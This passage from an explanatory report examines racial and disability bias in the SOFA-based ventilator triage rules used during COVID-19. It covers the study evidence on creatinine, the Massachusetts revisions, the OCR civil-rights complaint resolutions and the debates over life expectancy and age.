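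Sarkar and colleagues also found that all the scores were better calibrated in patients with SOFA scores of 12 or more, and that Black and Hispanic patients' lower risk appeared at low to moderately high scores. This fits the table above, and it means that the effect of the error depends on how severe the shortage is. When a hospital can treat only its top priority group, the cut-off falls between 5 and 9, depending on the rule, and a patient whose risk is overstated can lose a ventilator. When it can treat all but the lowest priority group, the cut-off is 12 or higher, where the error is smaller.

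### Why creatinine is the main suspect

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests they are failing. Miller and colleagues tested each of the six organ systems separately. Among patients with equal kidney points, Black patients had 9 per cent lower odds of death than White patients. Among patients with equal blood clotting points, Black patients had 9 per cent higher odds of death. They found no significant difference for the other four systems.

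Kidney points could overstate the risk for Black patients in two ways. Black patients have a higher average creatinine level than White patients whose kidneys work equally well, so the same test result can reflect better kidney function in a Black patient. Black patients are also more likely to have chronic kidney disease, which the records in this study listed for 20.4 per cent of Black admissions and 11.9 per cent of White admissions. SOFA scores the creatinine level the same way whether it rose overnight or has been high for years. Someone who has lived for years with a creatinine of 4 gets 3 points before the acute illness adds any.

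Chronic kidney disease doesn't fully explain the racial gap, which remained when the team excluded patients on dialysis and when it adjusted for age, long-term illness and the diagnosis on admission. The researchers could not identify the cause, though they suggested that chronic hardship may alter how the body responds to critical illness. They also argued that knowing whether a score is fair matters more to a triage planner than knowing why it fails.

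### Sicker on arrival

Two papers from the Yale New Haven Health system show how SOFA performed in patients with COVID-19, which the large studies from before the pandemic could not. The papers count as one body of evidence because their patients largely overlap. The health system computed SOFA automatically in its electronic records but never activated its triage protocol.

Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, analysed 2,320 patients. Within a day of admission, 19.8 per cent of Black patients had reached a SOFA score of 6 or more, compared with 13.5 per cent of White patients and 10.9 per cent of Hispanic patients. Many rules start to lower a patient's priority at a score of 6. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and long-term illness, Black patients' odds of scoring 6 or more were still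 49 per cent higher than White patients'.

Black patients' higher scores could mean that SOFA exaggerates their risk, that COVID-19 affects them more severely, or that they reach hospital later in the illness. Tolchin and colleagues leaned towards late arrival and suggested that past mistreatment might have made people wary of hospitals. They looked for a cause more specific to Black patients because Hispanic patients, uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, did not have higher adjusted odds of a high score. They called the idea tentative, since insurance is a poor measure of income.

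*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) examined deaths among 2,554 patients in the same system. Black patients had higher SOFA scores, yet 11.0 per cent of them died in hospital, compared with 14.6 per cent of White patients. The researchers concluded that using SOFA would have denied care to Black patients whose outcomes were similar to those of White patients, and that hospitals should not use it to decide who gets care.

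Much of the apparent racial error in these data could come from a score that ignores age. The median Black patient was 62 and the median White patient 75. Before any adjustment, Black patients with SOFA scores below 6 had about half the odds of dying that White patients did. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, language, insurance and long-term illness. A rule based on SOFA alone is still flawed, because it would give a 62-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same score equal priority. But the results suggest that a planner could correct some of the error without putting race into the formula.

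### The Boston scores

Riviello and colleagues used a rarer kind of data, scores that hospital staff had calculated because they expected to need them. Between 13 April and 22 May 2020, six hospitals in the Beth Israel Lahey system scored their intensive care patients under the Massachusetts rule. Nurses redeployed from other work took the data from patients' records. The hospitals added enough beds and ventilators, and no patient lost treatment because of a score. Of 608 patients, 498 had complete data, and 79 of those were Black. The study used the state's revised priority groups, which gave the highest priority only to scores of 1 and 2 and the lowest to scores of 6 to 8.

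Twelve of the 79 Black patients (15.2 per cent) were in the lowest group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1 per cent). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 4.6 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. When Black patients were compared with White patients alone, that probability was 7 per cent, above the threshold. At the other patients' rate, about six Black patients would have been in the lowest group, so the finding depends on about six additional patients.

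Advocates in Massachusetts had blamed racial differences in scores on the points for long-term illness. The study found a significant racial difference only in the combined score, not in those points, the SOFA points or the estimates of life expectancy that later replaced the list of illnesses. But Black patients were slightly more likely than others to get the worst mark on each part, and the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed real differences in the parts.

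The combined score had an AUC for death in hospital of 0.79 overall, 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. A calibration test found no significant error in either group. The researchers concluded that Black patients had lower priority because they were sicker, and that an accurate score could still perpetuate the effects of racism on health. The mix of illnesses supports this reading. Among the Black patients, 72.2 per cent had COVID-19, compared with 31.5 per cent of the White patients, and the priority groups did not differ by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it. The evidence for the score's accuracy is weaker, because a test with 79 Black patients would have detected only a large calibration error. The Boston results are therefore compatible with the smaller errors in the Miller study.

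If the score is accurate but the result still seems unjust, one alternative is to drop the score and draw lots. Riviello and colleagues simulated this for the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. They assumed that anyone refused a ventilator would die, and counted how many actual survivors would have died under each rule.

| Who gets a ventilator | Patients refused | Extra deaths using the score | Extra deaths using a lottery |
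|---|---|---|---|
| Priority scores 1–2 only | 140 | 76 (31.2%) | 88 (35.9%) |
| Priority scores 1–5 | 30 | 8 (3.3%) | 23 (9.6%) |

The difference was significant at the looser cut-off but not quite at the stricter one. The two lottery figures are not perfectly consistent. Likely survivors should make up the same share of the people a random draw refuses, however many it refuses, but they made up 63 per cent in the first row and 77 per cent in the second. At 63 per cent, the lottery in the second row would lose about 19 lives, still more than twice as many as the score.

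At the stricter cut-off, 18 of the 41 Black patients on ventilators (43.9 per cent) would have died needlessly, compared with 28.6 per cent of the others. At the looser cut-off, the figures were 2 of 41 and 6 of 203, too few deaths to compare. Yet the lottery did not consistently reduce extra deaths in any racial group. The study followed patients only until they left hospital, so it could not test the part of the Massachusetts rule meant to save life-years.

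### Studies that found no disadvantage

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, tested a rule whose points for SOFA and long-term illness were much like those in the first Massachusetts version. Medical students scored 1,127 patients daily between May and July 2020 at two hospitals served by University of Miami doctors. On their worst day in the study, 25 of 323 Black patients (7.7 per cent) and 55 of 711 White patients (7.7 per cent) were in the lowest priority group. Hispanic patients did no worse than others. Counting long-term illness as well as SOFA lowered the priority of 16 per cent of both Black and White patients.

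This is good evidence that a rule of this kind need not push Black patients down the list. But the study compared priority scores, not deaths, so it does not show that the score was accurate for them. Miller and colleagues made this criticism, and their own results illustrate it. Their Black and White patients were spread almost evenly across the priority groups, but death rates within the top group differed.

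The Miami result also depends on who is in the hospital. In the Miller study, adding long-term illness to the Pennsylvania SOFA bands lowered the priority of 9.6 per cent of Black admissions and 6.8 per cent of White admissions. Wunsch and colleagues found slightly more non-White patients in the lowest group under both rules they compared.

The simulation by Herington and colleagues in Rochester had the opposite result. With one ventilator for every two patients, every rule except the lottery gave ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients more often than to White patients. The gap was widest under the age-based rule and narrowest under New York's rule. Ranking by the full SOFA score gave a ventilator to 51.8 per cent of Black patients, against 50.1 per cent under the lottery. The simulation included patients with and without COVID-19, and the researchers noted that its results contradicted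 earlier work on patients with COVID-19 alone.

All of the large studies that compared predicted with actual deaths found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients. Studies disagree more about where Black patients rank, which varies with local patterns of age and illness. A hospital therefore can't tell from another city's results whether its own rule would refuse Black patients more often.

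### Bias among the people scoring

There is much less evidence on bias among the people who assign the scores. Prejudice has far more room to affect estimates of life expectancy than SOFA points, most of which depend on blood tests. On 28 April the Boston hospitals stopped using a list of long-term illnesses and instead asked attending doctors whether each patient was likely to survive one year and five years. The share of patients who got the full 4 points rose from 8.3 to 16.0 per cent. Doctors gave the full 4 points to 20.4 per cent of Black patients and 15.2 per cent of others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Riviello and colleagues could not check whether the forecasts were right for either group because they had no data on survival after discharge.

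The Massachusetts Department of Public Health addressed this risk in its revision of 20 October 2020. The treating doctor could not make the triage decision. Triage staff were to be trained in implicit bias and in disregarding details such as race and preferred language, which can appear as soon as they open the electronic record. Two doctors had to agree, with high confidence, before a patient got points for likely death within a year. An oversight committee was to review the process regularly. These safeguards can limit prejudice in individual decisions, but they do not correct a formula that overstates risk even when everyone applies it correctly.

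### Capping the kidney points

The same revision capped the SOFA points for high creatinine at 2, instead of 4, for anyone known to have chronic kidney disease. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health explained that people of colour were more likely to have the disease, and that COVID-19 had also hit them harder.

The cap can take at most 2 points off a SOFA score, so its effect depends on where the uncapped score falls within the state's bands. The table below shows patients with chronic kidney disease who would get 4 points for creatinine without the cap and who have no condition likely to cause death within a year.

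| SOFA score before the cap | SOFA score after | Priority score before and after | Colour group before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2, then 1 | red, then red |
| 9 | 7 | 2, then 2 | red, then red |
| 10 | 8 | 3, then 2 | orange, then red |
| 12 | 10 | 3, then 3 | orange, then orange |
| 14 | 12 | 4, then 3 | orange, then orange |

A patient whose score drops from 7 to 5 moves up a band but stays in the red group, which matters only if the hospital cannot treat everyone in that group. A patient whose score drops from 9 to 7 gains nothing. Only patients who start at 10 or 11 change colour. They move into the red group, so the cap could decide whether they get a ventilator in a severe shortage. Among patients likely to die within a year, who get 4 extra points, only those who start at 6 or 7 change colour, from yellow to orange.

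The cap therefore has its largest effect in a part of the scale where the racial error may be small. In the data from Miller and colleagues, Black patients with scores of 9 to 11 died slightly more often than White patients, and the score clearly overestimated Black patients' mortality only at lower values. Patients with chronic kidney disease are a minority of that group and may differ from the rest, so this does not prove the cap is misplaced, but it does show that planners need to check a correction at each cut-off as well as on average.

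The cap also misses many people. About four in five Black admissions in the Miller study had no recorded kidney disease, so a similar cap would not have changed their scores, even if their creatinine overstated their risk. People with little access to medical care are less likely to have the diagnosis the cap requires. In some patients with chronic kidney disease, the cap would partly hide a new and dangerous kidney injury. An advantage is that the rule never refers to race, so a White patient with the same disease gets the same adjustment.

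Ashana and colleagues tested a more drastic change, removing creatinine from SOFA for everyone, and found that it reduced the racial error in calibration. This supports the suspicion about creatinine, but they did not test the Massachusetts cap, which keeps the kidney points for most patients and limits them for some. Removing creatinine also discards information about patients whose kidneys are failing for the first time.

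In some patients, creatinine instead makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. According to the review *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, continuous dialysis alters both creatinine and urine output, the two measurements used to assign the kidney points. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have stopped working can have a fairly healthy creatinine reading.

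A simplified version of the score could make the kidney problem worse. *Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* describes the modified SOFA as useful when many patients arrive at once. It needs only one blood test, for creatinine. It drops the platelet count, measures oxygen with a sensor instead of a blood sample, and replaces the bilirubin test with a check for jaundice. It predicts deaths about as well as the original, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.83. But kidney function is now one of five items instead of one of six. The platelet item also underestimated Black patients' risk in the Miller study, which partly offset the kidney error, and the modified score loses that offset. Similar overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the modified score is equally accurate for Black and White patients.

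Planners could also replace SOFA. Ashana and colleagues found that LAPS2, a score built from laboratory data and other measurements, was better calibrated than SOFA, although it too overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, Bradley, Wallace and colleagues (2026) tested seven pneumonia scores on 1,780 Black and 6,479 White patients at eight hospitals in Louisville, Kentucky, with more encouraging results. Six of the seven ranked Black and White patients' risk of death equally well, and the seventh did better for Black patients. Among patients classed as severe, death rates did not differ significantly by race under six of the scores. Under the other, 8.4 per cent of Black patients died, against 11.4 per cent of White patients. These scores apply only to pneumonia, however, and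 a hospital short of ventilators also has to rank patients with strokes, heart failure and injuries.

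## Life expectancy, disability and the civil rights complaints

Massachusetts capped the kidney points because the SOFA score counted long-standing kidney damage as if it were new. Disabled people made the same complaint about other items in the score. They objected even more to rules that barred patients with certain diagnoses or gave worse scores to patients with fewer years to live. Beginning in March 2020, they took these objections to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the federal health department that enforces discrimination law in health care.

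The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state governments. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers bodies that receive federal money, including hospitals paid by Medicare and Medicaid, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies similar duties to health programmes. In a complaint against the state, the Arizona Center for Disability Law (2020) set out the two duties that matter most for triage. A state may not use eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless it can show that the criteria are necessary for the service. It must also make reasonable changes to its procedures for disabled people, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service.

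Disability groups filed complaints against Washington State on 23 March and against Alabama the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. On 28 March the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) issued a bulletin warning hospitals not to refuse care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life or worth. A national coalition eventually brought nearly a dozen complaints. After negotiating with OCR, the states rewrote their rules, and OCR closed the cases without finding anyone liable. The outcomes therefore show what one enforcement office would accept, but no court ruled on whether the original rules were illegal.

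### Alabama's list of conditions

The first case to close concerned a ten-year-old annex to Alabama's emergency plan, *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010). Once the governor proclaimed an emergency, hospitals were to check every patient with a respiratory illness against a list of conditions and offer no ventilator to anyone with a listed condition. The list included metastatic cancer, AIDS, advanced heart failure, dialysis and burns over more than 60 per cent of the body. It also covered neurological conditions, and the annex described people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". A hospital that ran out of machines could then withdraw them from patients with listed conditions. If that was not enough, it could lengthen the list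 or add age criteria.

In the same paragraph, the planners acknowledged that people with intellectual disabilities live into their sixties on average, so a short life cannot have been the reason for excluding them. The planners mentioned a lower chance of success on the ventilator but cited no evidence that intellectual disability lowers it. They asked doctors to assess how well a person had functioned socially, intellectually and professionally before the illness, which comes close to ranking people by social standing. Immediately after listing diagnoses, they told doctors to go by function rather than diagnosis.

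The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, argued that the state was denying treatment because of disability itself. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that OCR shared the concern and closed the case on 8 April. Alabama agreed to remove all links to the 2010 criteria, to announce that they were not in effect, and not to single out particular disabilities or use age cut-offs in future guidelines.

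The practical change was small, because Alabama had already published new guidelines on 28 February. But the old list was still on state web pages, and OCR could not tell whether hospitals might still apply it. That April, lawyers at the Network for Public Health Law (2020) described the list as part of the state's emergency plan and added that officials had since clarified it.

### Pennsylvania: from diagnoses to forecasts

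Pennsylvania's draft of 22 March used points and lowered the priority of patients with named impairments. Disability Rights Pennsylvania (2020) and other groups filed a complaint on 3 April against what they called a "health care rationing scheme". They alleged that the draft used disabilities as pre-existing conditions to set a priority score, without requiring anyone to assess the individual patient. Kelly Darr, Disability Rights Pennsylvania's legal director, also objected to the weight given to life expectancy, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that studies had found such estimates to be "the product of bias".

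OCR closed the case on 16 April after Pennsylvania removed the criteria that automatically lowered patients' priority because of particular disabilities, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). The state now required an individual assessment based on the best available medical evidence, and barred decisions based on stereotypes or quality of life.

The state's new guidelines addressed the objection to scoring diagnoses but not Darr's objection to scoring forecasts. FOX43, a local television station, reported that they still assigned points based on a patient's chances of surviving the next year and the next five years. Their stated aim was to save life-years as well as lives. A doctor could no longer give someone points just for having a listed condition, but could still give points for a forecast based partly on that condition.

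### Tennessee, Utah and the later cases

HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) summarises a complaint that the state's plan would have disqualified people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia from ventilators in a shortage. One complainant had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. A news article tracked by News Sniffer reported that the original plan had excluded people with ALS who needed a ventilator or help with everyday activities. In a letter of 27 March, the Bazelon Center (2020), a legal organisation for people with mental disabilities, argued that federal law bound Tennessee's hospitals, health plans and insurers as well as the state.

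On 26 June Tennessee agreed to much more than Pennsylvania had. It dropped the exclusions and told doctors to consider only the risk of imminent death. Hospitals could no longer lower a patient's priority because age or disability meant the patient would need more resources. They had to adjust the SOFA score for existing disabilities, and they could not reassign a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), a statement from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and its partners, called Tennessee the first state to explicitly eliminate longer-term survival as a factor. More precisely, Tennessee was the first to remove it from an existing plan in response to a complaint, since New York's 2015 guideline had never counted it.

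A complaint filed on 6 April said Utah's guidelines "explicitly and implicitly deprioritize people with disabilities for care", as quoted in the Center for Public Representation's *CPR Supports Filing of Additional Complaints Regarding Illegal Disability Discrimination* (2020). The guidelines excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease, dementia, cystic fibrosis and other disabilities that required help with daily living. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) reports that on 20 August Utah accepted the same kinds of changes as Tennessee and also told hospitals to remove life expectancy and resource use from their own plans. Utah's plan was "the best yet", according to Roger Severino, OCR's director.

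Utah also barred hospitals from pressing patients to give up treatment. According to The Arc's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge Raises Bar*, hospitals could no longer impose blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources, or require patients to agree to a particular end-of-life plan to receive care. Without these limits, a hospital could have bypassed the scoring rules and shortened its queue by getting patients to forgo ventilators, because those patients never enter the ranking.

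The table below shows which changes OCR announced in each case, as listed in the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (June 2021). The January 2021 column covers North Carolina, two Texas planning bodies and the Indian Health Service, whose plans OCR dealt with together.

| Change announced | Alabama, Apr 2020 | Pennsylvania, Apr 2020 | Tennessee, Jun 2020 | Utah, Aug 2020 | Four bodies, Jan 2021 | Arizona, May 2021 |
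|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion or automatic low priority for a diagnosis | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No use of long-term life expectancy | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No lower priority for needing more time or resources | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adjustments to the survival score | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Home ventilators stay with their users | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
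| No pressure to forgo treatment | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

By August 2020 OCR had a standard set of terms, which it used again in January and May 2021. A "no" in the table means only that the announcement did not mention the change. Pennsylvania, for example, had already revised its SOFA instructions by 10 April, according to the Arizona Center for Disability Law.

Disability Rights North Carolina (2020) took part in the advisory group's discussions of the state's triage rule and wrote to the state health department on 27 March about discriminatory provisions. After a round of revisions, it wrote again on 3 April to object to the use of major illnesses and long-range survival predictions. Three weeks passed without further consultation, and on 5 May the organization filed a federal complaint.

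### Arizona's attempt at a compromise

Arizona's case is the best documented, because both the drafters and the complainants explained themselves in detail. Eight physician-ethicists wrote the rule in April 2020 for all the state's hospitals (Mayer, Beyda and Johnston 2021, *Arizona Hospitals and Health Systems’ Statewide Collaboration Producing a Triage Protocol*). They agreed with the disability groups on several points from the start. They used no exclusion list, disregarded quality of life, and ruled out reassigning home ventilators.

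The group agreed in principle with counting life-years but worried about "double jeopardy", in which people whose lives racism and poor access to care had shortened would then lose priority for having shorter lives. As a compromise, the group counted only near-term life expectancy, giving patients worse scores if doctors expected them to die within one year or within five. Arizona activated its crisis standards on 29 June, allowing hospitals to use the rule if they ran out of beds or ventilators.

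On 17 July the Arizona Center for Disability Law, other organisations and two disabled people filed their complaint. They challenged the forecasts, the unmodified SOFA score and the lack of a ban on considering how long a patient would need treatment. Justice in Aging (2020), a legal group for older people, announced it alongside a complaint against a Texas regional council that oversaw emergency services for 8 million people. The complainants wanted Arizona to consider only the risk of imminent death, as Tennessee had just agreed to do.

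Mayer and colleagues objected that social media posts had misdescribed the protocol as letting doctors refuse scarce care to older and disabled people. The protocol did not exclude anyone by diagnosis, but in a severe shortage low-priority patients would get no ventilator, so a few points could have the same effect as an exclusion. The complainants asked Arizona to amend its standards rather than abandon them. *Arizona’s Crisis Standards of Care and Fair Allocation of Resources During COVID-19* (2020) defended having written standards because staff deciding case by case could be arbitrary or biased.

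The Arizona Department of Health Services' *COVID-19 Addendum* (2021) replaced the rule that spring. The new version allows decisions to be based only on short-term survival, according to the Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). OCR announced the agreement on 25 May 2021. It was the tenth of its kind, and the first nine all dated from the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021). OCR therefore kept its position through a change of government. No hospital ever used the old rule, though some came close in summer 2020, the state's health director said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint*.

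### Disabilities that raise a SOFA score

SOFA's brain score depends on the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a clinician gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. The scale was poorly suited to people who could not speak or move on command before they fell ill. One of the Arizona complainants, Joseph Zachary, was a 27-year-old man with cerebral palsy who did not speak and could not make purposeful movements.

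Someone who is awake and follows commands but cannot speak gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds 2 SOFA points. Someone who is awake but can neither speak nor move at all gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which adds 3. Suppose that person catches COVID-19 and the other five organ systems add 5 points. Under New York's guideline, a score of 5 is in the red group and a score of 8 is in the yellow group, so the patient would lose top priority because of the disability alone. In Massachusetts, the same 3 points could raise a patient's score from 7 to 10 and so move the patient from red to orange under the October 2020 groups.

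The other five rows have the same weakness. The Arizona complaint gave an example for each:

- a history of polio can leave a person with low oxygen readings when off breathing support;
- rheumatoid arthritis can come with a chronically low platelet count;
- sickle cell anaemia often keeps bilirubin high;
- quadriplegia can cause permanently low blood pressure;
- polycystic kidney disease can keep creatinine high.

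A person paralysed by a spinal cord injury who cannot speak, and whose mean blood pressure is usually below 70, would have a total of 4 SOFA points on an ordinary day.

The complainants wanted patients scored on their actual risk of death, without counting features of a disability that don't affect that risk. This is difficult because some lasting impairments do affect it. For instance, weak breathing muscles can make pneumonia more dangerous. The large studies of SOFA's errors compared patients by race or ethnicity, so they don't estimate how much the score overstates risk for patients with each kind of disability.

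The Massachusetts Department of Public Health included one of the more detailed sets of accommodations in its October 2020 revision. Under it, impairments that predate the acute illness should not raise a patient's SOFA score unless they are believed to directly and substantially affect the chance of surviving that illness with treatment. Patients must have the interpreters and assistive technology they need for an accurate assessment. For someone with a significant communication disability, this can mean letting a relative or personal assistant stay at the bedside in protective equipment, even when the hospital has banned visitors.

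Unlike the kidney cap, this adjustment has no set number of points. A triage officer has to find out what the patient could do before the illness and decide how many points to remove, within the 90 minutes that the state allows for a first assessment. This flexibility lets officers account for different disabilities, but two officers could give the same patient different scores. An officer who underestimates disabled people's chances could also keep the points by applying the exception for impairments that affect survival. The state therefore required two doctors to review any decision to withhold or withdraw critical care from patients with certain disabilities, and recommended adding one with expertise in the disability.

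### Time on the ventilator, and home ventilators

Planners who want to save the most lives have a reason to consider how long each patient will need a ventilator, because a rule that ignores this can save fewer people. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator for the next 20 days. One patient needs it for all 20 and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Two others each need it for 10 days and have a 60 per cent chance. Treating the first patient saves 0.8 lives on average, while treating the other two, one after the other, saves 1.2.

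The complainants argued that it is discrimination to use a disability that slows recovery as a reason to deny care to someone likely to survive. OCR agreed, but the terms varied by state. Tennessee hospitals may not count resource use or duration "on the basis of age or disability", so a planner could still argue for counting a long stay that had some other cause. Utah rescinded both criteria altogether. Massachusetts barred decisions based on a perception that a person's disability would require more resources, including extra staff time and a longer stay.

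A patient who recovers slowly could lose the ventilator when staff reassess. In April 2020 the Center for Public Representation (2020) and other groups urged Massachusetts hospitals to allow disabled patients a longer trial on the ventilator. Under the October revision, clinicians were to allow for differences in recovery consistent with an underlying disability. However, hospitals could shorten the trial for everyone when many patients were waiting.

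People who use a ventilator every day had a more basic fear, that a hospital would take their own machine and give it to someone with a better chance of survival. A rule that only maximised survivors could justify doing so. The ban on taking these machines therefore puts the user's prior claim ahead of maximising survivors. It can also save lives if people who would have stayed away from hospital out of fear now come for treatment.

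The protection covers only the patient's own ventilator. Tennessee's revised plan still let hospitals withdraw hospital ventilators from patients who weren't improving, with or without consent, according to the article tracked by News Sniffer. A person whose home ventilator was too weak for a severe infection would have to compete for a hospital one like anyone else.

### Why life expectancy was the deepest dispute

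A state could drop an exclusion list or adjust a SOFA score and still aim to save the most lives, but removing life expectancy from its triage criteria meant giving up the aim of saving the most life-years.

The argument for counting life-years is strongest when patients' life expectancies differ greatly. Suppose two patients have the same chance of surviving pneumonia, but one will die of cancer within three months and the other can expect to live for 30 years. Under a rule that considers only the present illness, the hospital would draw lots, and half the time it would gain three months of life instead of 30 years. People can regret that result without thinking that the cancer patient's life is worth less or that its quality is poor.

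The complainants had several replies of unequal strength. One was that doctors cannot make these forecasts. Donna Jeffrey, an Arizona complainant with muscular dystrophy, was told as a child that she would not live past 21, and was 47 when she filed. Doctors had expected Joseph Zachary to live for about two weeks. These cases show how wrong a prognosis for a disabled child can be, but not how often, because people who died when their doctors expected could not file complaints. Both forecasts were also decades old and quite different from an estimate of whether an adult will survive five years. The Center for Public Representation argued more generally that even five-year predictions are extremely difficult in normal conditions and nearly impossible in a rushed triage decision, and that little published research supports them.

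Unreliable forecasts would save fewer life-years, but they need not harm any particular group, as prejudiced forecasts would. If doctors routinely assume that disabled people will die sooner than they do, the errors all count against disabled people, and a points table makes those errors look objective. Darr made this claim in Pennsylvania, and the Bazelon Center warned that long-term predictions introduce mistaken stereotypes about disabled and older people's lives. Better forecasts could, at least in theory, address both unreliability and prejudice.

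Even accurate forecasts would leave the problem that Arizona's drafters called double jeopardy. The Arizona complaint cited a World Health Organization estimate that people with severe mental disorders die 10 to 25 years early, partly because they get worse medical care. It also noted the shorter life expectancy of Black and Native Americans. But a score that looks only five years ahead leaves out much of that gap. A 40-year-old who can expect 15 more years instead of 40 loses no priority. The disadvantage affects the score mainly through patients who already have serious heart, lung or kidney disease. Still, in the study by Miller and colleagues, counting long-term illness lowered the priority of a larger share of Black patients than White patients.

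The same objection applies to short-term survival, since people who have had worse care also arrive sicker. Disability groups nevertheless accepted ranking by short-term survival, with adjustments. One reason to treat it differently from life expectancy is that a ventilator is meant to get a patient through the acute illness. The treatment is likely to fail if the patient probably won't survive even with the machine, but it has worked if the patient recovers and dies of something else four years later.

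The last reply would hold even without any error or past injustice. Severino repeatedly said that disabled people have "equal worth and dignity", and on one reading of that principle, a person with three years left to live has as strong a claim to treatment as a person with thirty. A planner who accepts this reading cannot count life-years at all, even if the forecasts are accurate.

The legal test does not settle the matter either. It lets a state use criteria that tend to screen out disabled people if the service needs them, and whether triage needs to consider life expectancy depends on its aim. A service can hardly avoid considering it if the aim is to save the most life-years, but doesn't need to if the aim is to save the most lives. OCR's announcements ruled out "long-term life expectancy" without explaining why saving life-years was not a legitimate aim or stating how many years count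 as long-term.

### The one-year horizon in Massachusetts

Massachusetts ended up between the two aims, after narrowing its points for long-term illness twice in just over six months. (Later revisions to the process, and the committee that made them, are a separate story.)

| Version | What added 2 points | What added 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020 | a major condition that substantially affects long-term survival | a severe condition, with death likely within a year |
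| 20 April 2020 | death likely within five years | death likely within a year |
| 20 October 2020 | nothing | death likely within a year, if two doctors agree with high confidence |

The Center for Public Representation and its partners responded to the April revision within four days. They asked hospitals to drop the five-year forecast and to consider life expectancy only for conditions highly likely to cause death in less than a year. They also recommended New York's model, which considers only whether a patient will survive the acute illness. By October Massachusetts had adopted the one-year limit, explaining that disregarding long-term life expectancy would reduce the effect of disparities caused by social inequity.

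A one-year horizon still gives lower priority to patients who will die within months whatever happens, which is the part of the life-years argument that is hardest to reject. It also means doctors only have to forecast survival over a shorter period. But it drops nearly all the rest of the argument, because a patient expected to live two years now ranks the same as one expected to live forty.

The change would reverse the outcome for the three patients compared earlier. Patient B, who is 72 and has a SOFA score of 5 and a cancer likely to cause death in about three years, had 3 points under the April rules and has 1 under the October rules. Patient A, who is 30 and has a SOFA score of 11, has 3 points under both. They tied in April, and the ventilator went to A because A is younger, but in October it goes to B. The state also narrowed the red group to scores of 1 and 2, so if the hospital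 can treat only that group, A gets no intensive care.

Patient C, with the same SOFA score as B but less than a year to live, still has 5 points and comes last. The state described the October rule as taking duration of benefit into account "to a limited extent". The rule does affect a limited number of people, but it gives duration of benefit as much weight as before, so a patient likely to die within a year still ranks behind every patient who isn't. The state could have limited the effect on these patients too by giving them 1 or 2 points.

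Because the forecast matters so much, the state restricted how doctors could make it. They must have objective evidence that the patient's own condition is severe enough to cause death within a year, and a diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease, heart failure or dementia is not enough by itself. When the records are incomplete, doctors must make conservative judgements. Staff may not use quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, because such measures don't reflect how disabled people value their own lives.

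Scoring in the Boston hospitals in spring 2020 had already shown the need for these limits. The share of patients with the full 4 points almost doubled after doctors' own, unchecked forecasts replaced the list of illnesses. Disability groups and OCR had both asked for individual assessment, but it does not necessarily produce a better score than a diagnosis list.

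## Age as a tie-breaker and as a predictor of survival

In its October 2020 revision, Massachusetts dropped the five-year forecast and stopped telling hospitals to break ties between adults by age. Advocates for older people had objected to age in triage rules across the country, and deleting it took only a few lines of text and no new forecasts. But studies published since then suggest that leaving age out would lead to more deaths in a real shortage, including among younger Black and Hispanic patients.

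### Cut-off, tie-breaker and predictor

Planners have used age in three ways. An age cut-off bars everyone above a certain age from treatment, however good their chances. An age tie-breaker puts the younger patient first when the rest of the rule ranks two patients equally, usually on the ground that the younger one has had less of a life. As a predictor, age counts only because older patients die more often than equally ill younger ones.

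Age cut-offs had few defenders by 2020. Utah's guidelines excluded some patients by age until August of that year, when the state agreed to assess each patient individually, according to HHS. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* reports the American Geriatrics Society's position that excluding people by age violates federal law. A cut-off is also a poor way to save the most lives, because a limit of 80 would turn away a fit 81-year-old but admit a 79-year-old who is almost certain to die.

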